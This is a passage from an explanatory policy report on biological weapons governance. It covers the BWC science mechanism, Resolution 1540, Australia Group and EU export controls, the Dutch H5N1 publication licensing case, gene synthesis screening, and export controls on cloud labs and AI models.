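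Cost is a fair objection because the treaty's members often pay late. The BWC Working Group draft would enlarge the ISU from four people to seven, but one passage assigns the three new staff to both mechanisms and other new tasks, while another assigns all three to science. Members would pay the travel costs of the 25 committee members but not those of the Review Group's experts, who could take part online. Poorer countries might therefore be entitled to join the Review Group, the inclusive half of the hybrid, but be unable to send anyone. To protect the budget, the draft adds a 5% reserve, a larger voluntary fund to cover late payments, and payment plans for states that are three years behind, but these measures would not force a government to pay.

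Some of the delay comes from linking the science body to cooperation and verification. In August delegates rearranged the text so that the decisions on the science and cooperation mechanisms would mirror each other. The draft also calls for a new working group on verification, which would report by the Eleventh Review Conference. A government that welcomes scientific advice can therefore block it because of a dispute over export licences or inspections. States that care more about cooperation or verification also have little reason to approve and pay for a science body on its own. Some delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would work better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of the BWC's cooperation clause. But the Protocol bans only use, so scientific advice under it would most naturally help investigators after an attack, whereas Brockmann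 and colleagues wanted early warning of technologies that could make an attack easier.

Governments could also ignore the advice, since the mechanism would have no power to make decisions. The chemical weapons board has no such power either, but it advises an organisation whose director and inspectors can act on its advice. The BWC's experts would report mainly to the annual meeting. Since 2022 that meeting has done little more than schedule the following year's talks, because Russia objects to how observers take part and members have been unable to adopt rules of procedure. If that continues, the meeting might be unable to discuss the experts' report.

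## What does she want from export controls, Resolution 1540 and national authorities?

Bauer wants governments to control exports based on what the buyer will do with an item, as well as whether it is on a list. She also wants inspectors who can examine a company's computers, because knowledge can now leave a country without passing through customs. Most of this, unlike the scientific advisory board, needs no consensus in Geneva, because a government can change its own licensing and inspections. But a buyer it turns away may still find a supplier in a country with weaker controls.

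### How the rules fit together

The BWC bans transfers for weapons purposes but does not specify how governments should run export controls. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) explain in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that Resolution 1540 adds legal force to some of the treaty's duties, while the Australia Group supplies practical detail.

| Rules | Who follows them | What they add | What they leave open |
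| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BWC, Article III | Members of the treaty | A ban on transferring biological weapons or helping others acquire them | How to control exports |
| Resolution 1540 | All UN member states | A duty to have export controls and penalties | Which items to control |
| Australia Group | 42 states and the EU, by informal agreement | Shared control lists and licensing guidelines | Whether to grant a particular licence |
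| EU and national law | Exporters | A legal obligation to apply for a licence | How officials judge each case |

Suppose a German company wants to sell a fermenter to a laboratory abroad. The Australia Group's members have agreed which fermenters are sensitive, and EU law requires the company to apply for a licence to export one of these. The German export control office decides whether to grant it. If the company ships the fermenter without applying, Germany must be able to punish it, because Resolution 1540 requires every state to have civil or criminal penalties.

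The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member state, including those outside the BWC. Bauer has written little about it. *Bio Plus X* only lists it in a table, and her fullest treatment is a section of *Strategic trade controls* (Bauer, Dunne and Mićić, 2011), a yearbook chapter mostly about nuclear and missile cases. The section describes the resolution as the legal basis on which countries introduced or tightened controls on exports, transit and brokering. Malaysia, for example, referred to the resolution when it passed a comprehensive law in 2010, becoming the second South East Asian country, after Singapore, to pass one. But the resolution's wording let countries interpret their duties differently.

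Bauer and her co-authors value Resolution 1540 mainly as a reason to help countries train licensing and customs officers, which was Bauer's own work for years. They do not ask the Security Council to rewrite it. The Security Council committee that oversees the resolution has since issued a guide on national export controls, and its next comprehensive review is due in 2027, the same year as the BWC's review conference. Bauer's complaint about compartments would be a good reason to plan the two reviews together.

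Fewer than a quarter of the world's states belong to the Australia Group, which is an obvious weakness, but its influence extends beyond its members. Bauer and Bromley (2016), in *The Dual-Use Export Control Policy Review*, point out that some countries outside the EU adopt the EU's control list, which combines the lists of the Australia Group and similar groups for nuclear, missile and conventional military technology. These countries, however, have no vote on what goes into the list. Brockmann and colleagues say the groups have resisted joint discussions of their lists, even where the lists overlap, mainly because their memberships differ.

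### The dispute over Article X

A government whose laboratories cannot get a fermenter may feel that a group it does not belong to has overridden its right to peaceful exchange under Article X of the BWC. The supplier can reply that Article III forbids it to help a weapons programme, and that it needs a licensing system to find out who the buyer is. The treaty supports both arguments but contains no test for deciding between them in a particular case.

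Bauer and colleagues recognised part of the problem in 2011, when they wrote that Resolution 1540 had widened a "Western-defined export control agenda". Discussions by then included disease surveillance and the handling of hazardous materials, which mattered more to developing countries. The EU was also setting up regional centres where partner countries would propose their own projects. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that BWC members treat help with digital tools as a form of Article X cooperation.

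This might persuade more governments that they gain something from the system, but it does not address the complaint of a country that wanted a fermenter and received training instead. Data on how often and why suppliers refuse biological exports would help. Bauer and colleagues found that only a few states published any data on how they enforced dual-use controls, so outsiders could not tell whether the controls often blocked peaceful research.

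### Why lists are not enough

In an undated essay for SIPRI, written after the EU adopted new non-proliferation plans in December 2008, Bauer argues that the danger depends on how people use an item rather than on the item itself. A control list can cover a type of equipment, but it doesn't show whether the user is a vaccine maker or a weapons programme. Lists also take time to change. Brockmann and colleagues found in 2019 that no control specifically covered bioprinters, which print living tissue. Some 3D printers contained controlled lasers, but the lasers were controlled only because they could be used in conventional weapons.

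Governments partly fill these gaps with catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item when someone knows or suspects that it will contribute to a weapon. Small commercial drones, for example, were not on the relevant control list in 2019, but an exporter would still need a licence if the buyer might use them to deliver a biological agent. The BWC's general-purpose criterion works on the same principle.

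Under the EU rules that Bauer and Bromley examined, officials could tell a company that an unlisted item needed a licence, and a company that knew an item was meant for weapons use had to notify them. Member states could extend this duty to companies that had grounds to suspect such a use. Bauer and Bromley heard that practice varied considerably. When officials had no concerns about an export, some countries issued a licence while others replied that none was necessary. Governments told each other about refusals but not approvals, so they could not easily see how others had judged similar cases. Bauer and Bromley wanted them to agree on a common interpretation of the rules and share information about both refusals and approvals.

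Catch-all controls stop some exports. Bauer and colleagues report that British customs and border officials intervened 81 times over unlisted items between April 2009 and March 2010, by warning the exporter or stopping the goods. But the controls only work if someone finds out what the buyer intends. Leaked American diplomatic cables described how Iranian organisations had tried to buy unlisted German equipment for testing missiles through front companies and false end-users. For a conviction, German investigators had to show that the intermediaries knew where the equipment was going.

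Bauer suggested in 2020 that this approach "could inspire other regimes". In her example, governments might agree to block exports of unlisted technology intended for autonomous weapons beyond any human control, without restricting every camera or computer chip that such a weapon might contain. But governments have not agreed which autonomous weapons are unacceptable, whereas catch-all controls on biological exports rest on a ban that nearly every state accepts. Bauer acknowledged that a similar EU proposal on human rights abuses was controversial, though the EU adopted a version of it in 2021 for unlisted surveillance technology. So the idea can spread to new areas when governments agree on the use they want to prevent. It offers less to the BWC, which already defines its ban by purpose.

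### Exports without a shipment

A researcher can export knowledge by emailing a genetic sequence, giving a lecture abroad or letting a foreign colleague download software. Officials call these intangible transfers. In her 2020 essay, Bauer wrote that borders cannot serve their usual function when people use cloud computing or download files from a server. She thought extending the law to these transfers might be fairly easy, but enforcing it much harder.

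Bauer wanted auditors to inspect exporters rather than cargo. They would visit a company, examine its records and compare what it sent abroad with the licences it held. Bauer and Bromley wanted customs services to assign more staff to this work and learn how to search computers and emails. Since auditors cannot check every message, Bauer also wanted officials to talk to universities and companies, so that people would recognise a sensitive transfer before they made it.

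This seems sensible but expensive. Bauer and Bromley note that Britain's export control office shrank from 146 staff to 115 between 2003 and 2006, although the government considered its staffing adequate. Biology also has more kinds of exporter than most fields. The important exporters of nuclear or missile technology are mainly companies, but in biology officials must also reach universities, hospitals, research institutes and amateur laboratories. Many of these have never applied for an export licence and belong to no industry association that could tell them about the rules.

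Even when inspectors find a violation, it is hard to prosecute. In the SIPRI essay, Bauer explains that prosecutors must prove intent or a weapons use, often with secret intelligence or evidence from the country that runs the suspected programme. She adds that many investigators and prosecutors see only one such case in a career, and that no national or international system existed for passing on what they had learned. She returned to the subject in *WMD-Related Dual-Use Trade Control Offences in the European Union* (Bauer 2013). She also wants authorities to treat exporters who break the rules out of ignorance differently from dishonest ones, because advice can prevent only the violations that come from ignorance.

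Strict controls can also do harm. Laboratories routinely send samples across borders to identify diseases, and a licensing delay during an outbreak could hold up diagnostic equipment. Brockmann and colleagues therefore said emergency procedures were needed.

### The Dutch influenza case

The best-known test of export controls on biological knowledge began in September 2011, when researchers at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the University of Wisconsin announced that they had produced strains of H5N1 avian influenza that spread easily among mammals. Kanetake recounts in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* that scientists and the public disagreed about whether the researchers should publish. The work might help the world prepare for a pandemic, but terrorists might misuse it.

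The Dutch authorities decided that the Erasmus manuscript contained sensitive technology and that its author needed an export licence to publish it. He objected but applied, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. The American journal *Science* published the paper that June. He also challenged the licence requirement in court, without success. An appeals court "dodged" the decision in 2015, *Science* reported, and so did not settle whether the government had been right.

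The argument was over an exemption for basic scientific research. The Australia Group and the EU both defined this as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". The researchers could say that they were studying how a virus adapts to a new host, which is a fundamental question in biology. An official could reply that they had set out to produce a virus with a particular property, or that preparing for a pandemic is itself a practical aim. Both descriptions fit the experiments, so an official applying the word "primarily" has to rank the researchers' motives, and scientists usually have several.

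Another exemption covers information that is already public, but it is little use to a scientist with an unpublished paper. The findings become public only when the journal publishes them, after the scientist has already taken the step for which the authorities wanted a licence.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity became involved before *Nature* published the American researchers' paper, but the export licensing authority did not intervene. Brockmann and colleagues note that the American and Dutch teams had used different approaches and that their papers differed in substance, so the difference in treatment does not necessarily mean that Dutch rules were stricter. They also believed that the Dutch court case was the only one of its kind in Europe and probably in the world. The case shows that the exemption is unclear, but it is not evidence that licensing offices often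 interfere with publication.

In *Setting the Publication of Dual-Use Research Under the Export Authorisation Process* (2015), Charatsis used the case to ask whether trade controls are a suitable way to oversee research at all. There is a good argument that they come too late, because by the time a scientist submits a paper, the experiment is over and colleagues may already know the results. A funder can ask about possible misuse while there is still time to change the experiment. Three large British funders of biological research added such questions to their application forms in 2005, and Brockmann and colleagues wanted more countries to do the same.

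Bauer and Bromley accepted that controls could threaten academic freedom, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. They wanted clearer definitions, guidance for researchers and codes of conduct. The EU replaced its main export control law in 2021, but *The Implications of the EU's Dual-Use Export Control Regulation 2021/821*, a working paper for universities, finds that the new law can still conflict with academic freedom. Lauriane Héau of SIPRI warns that universities already struggle to apply export controls and that newer research security rules could add to their difficulties.

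### What *Bio Plus X* asked of governments, universities and companies

Brockmann and colleagues recommended that each government set up a "Biology Plus X" working group. Officials responsible for foreign affairs, the economy, health, science and education would meet regularly with those who issue export licences and enforce the rules. This is the clearest practical version of Bauer's call to break down compartments. If health officials heard about a new remote laboratory service, for example, licensing officials could learn of it at the next meeting and ask whether the company knew the export rules. Brockmann and colleagues did not say who should lead the group or what power it would have over the ministries. Without a leader, the group could easily meet without achieving much.

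They also wanted governments to map the universities, institutes and companies that combine biology with other new technologies. Officials could then decide whom to advise and whom to audit. Countries with experienced inspectors might develop special audits for biotechnology, particularly for companies that make DNA to order.

Some of these companies already screen their customers. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, check who is buying and examine doubtful orders individually. In 2019 it had seven members, which made about 80% of the DNA sold commercially worldwide. Brockmann and colleagues hoped that other companies would adopt similar checks, which could reduce the need for new export controls. But screening is expensive for small companies, and a buyer with something to hide has reason to choose a supplier that does not screen. Brockmann and colleagues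 suggested that governments discuss screening guidance for companies that run experiments remotely, and that these companies keep databases of trusted customers, but they did not recommend making screening compulsory.

They thought universities should require every natural science student to study research ethics, biosafety and the relevant law, starting in the first degree, with more depth for doctoral students. They had found few or no compulsory courses of this kind. They wanted universities to take the lead and governments to help pay. Such teaching might influence the careless exporters Bauer describes, because a scientist who has never heard of export controls will not think to ask for a licence. It would not stop someone determined to build a weapon.

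### SIPRI's later work on cloud laboratories and AI

Bauer's colleagues have since written papers on export controls for newer technologies. She did not co-write these papers, but several are by Brockmann and Bromley, her former co-authors.

Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, discuss companies that let customers run experiments in automated laboratories over the internet. A customer in one country can use equipment in another without buying or moving it, so export controls built around the sale of machines may not cover the transaction. They recommend that EU and Australia Group countries follow the industry closely, publish guidance and contact the companies directly. *Bio Plus X* had described it as somewhat reassuring that these services required customers to belong to a company or university, but this requirement only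 helps if someone verifies the customer's affiliation.

Export controls are harder to apply to AI models. In a 2026 paper for SIPRI on military and security uses of AI, Brockmann explains that a model or its training data may need a licence if it counts as software "specially designed" for a controlled item, or as technology required to make one. General machine learning methods would rarely qualify because they have so many other uses. A data set selected and labelled for one sensitive task is more likely to qualify. Catch-all controls also apply if the exporter knows that the buyer wants a model for biological weapons. Brockmann wants governments to publish clearer guidance because some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

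AI might also help licensing officials. Brockmann and Héau (2025), in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, report that in most countries the workload of licensing offices has grown faster than their staff. Software could compare an item's technical description with the control lists and suggest whether it needs a licence. Their most concrete example is a South Korean system that makes a first assessment of large numbers of items for nuclear reactors. They offer no comparable example from biology, where the same equipment often has many legitimate uses. Smith and colleagues add that officials must remain accountable for decisions and that poorer countries may not be able to afford such systems.

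These tools would do little about AI models that developers publish openly. Export controls generally exempt software and information in the public domain, and a developer who posts a model online has no particular buyer to investigate. Brockmann accepts that governments could not control every widely useful model without seriously disrupting trade and AI development. Governments could try to review the most dangerous biological models before release, as the Dutch authorities did with a manuscript, but they would need to know about the release in advance.
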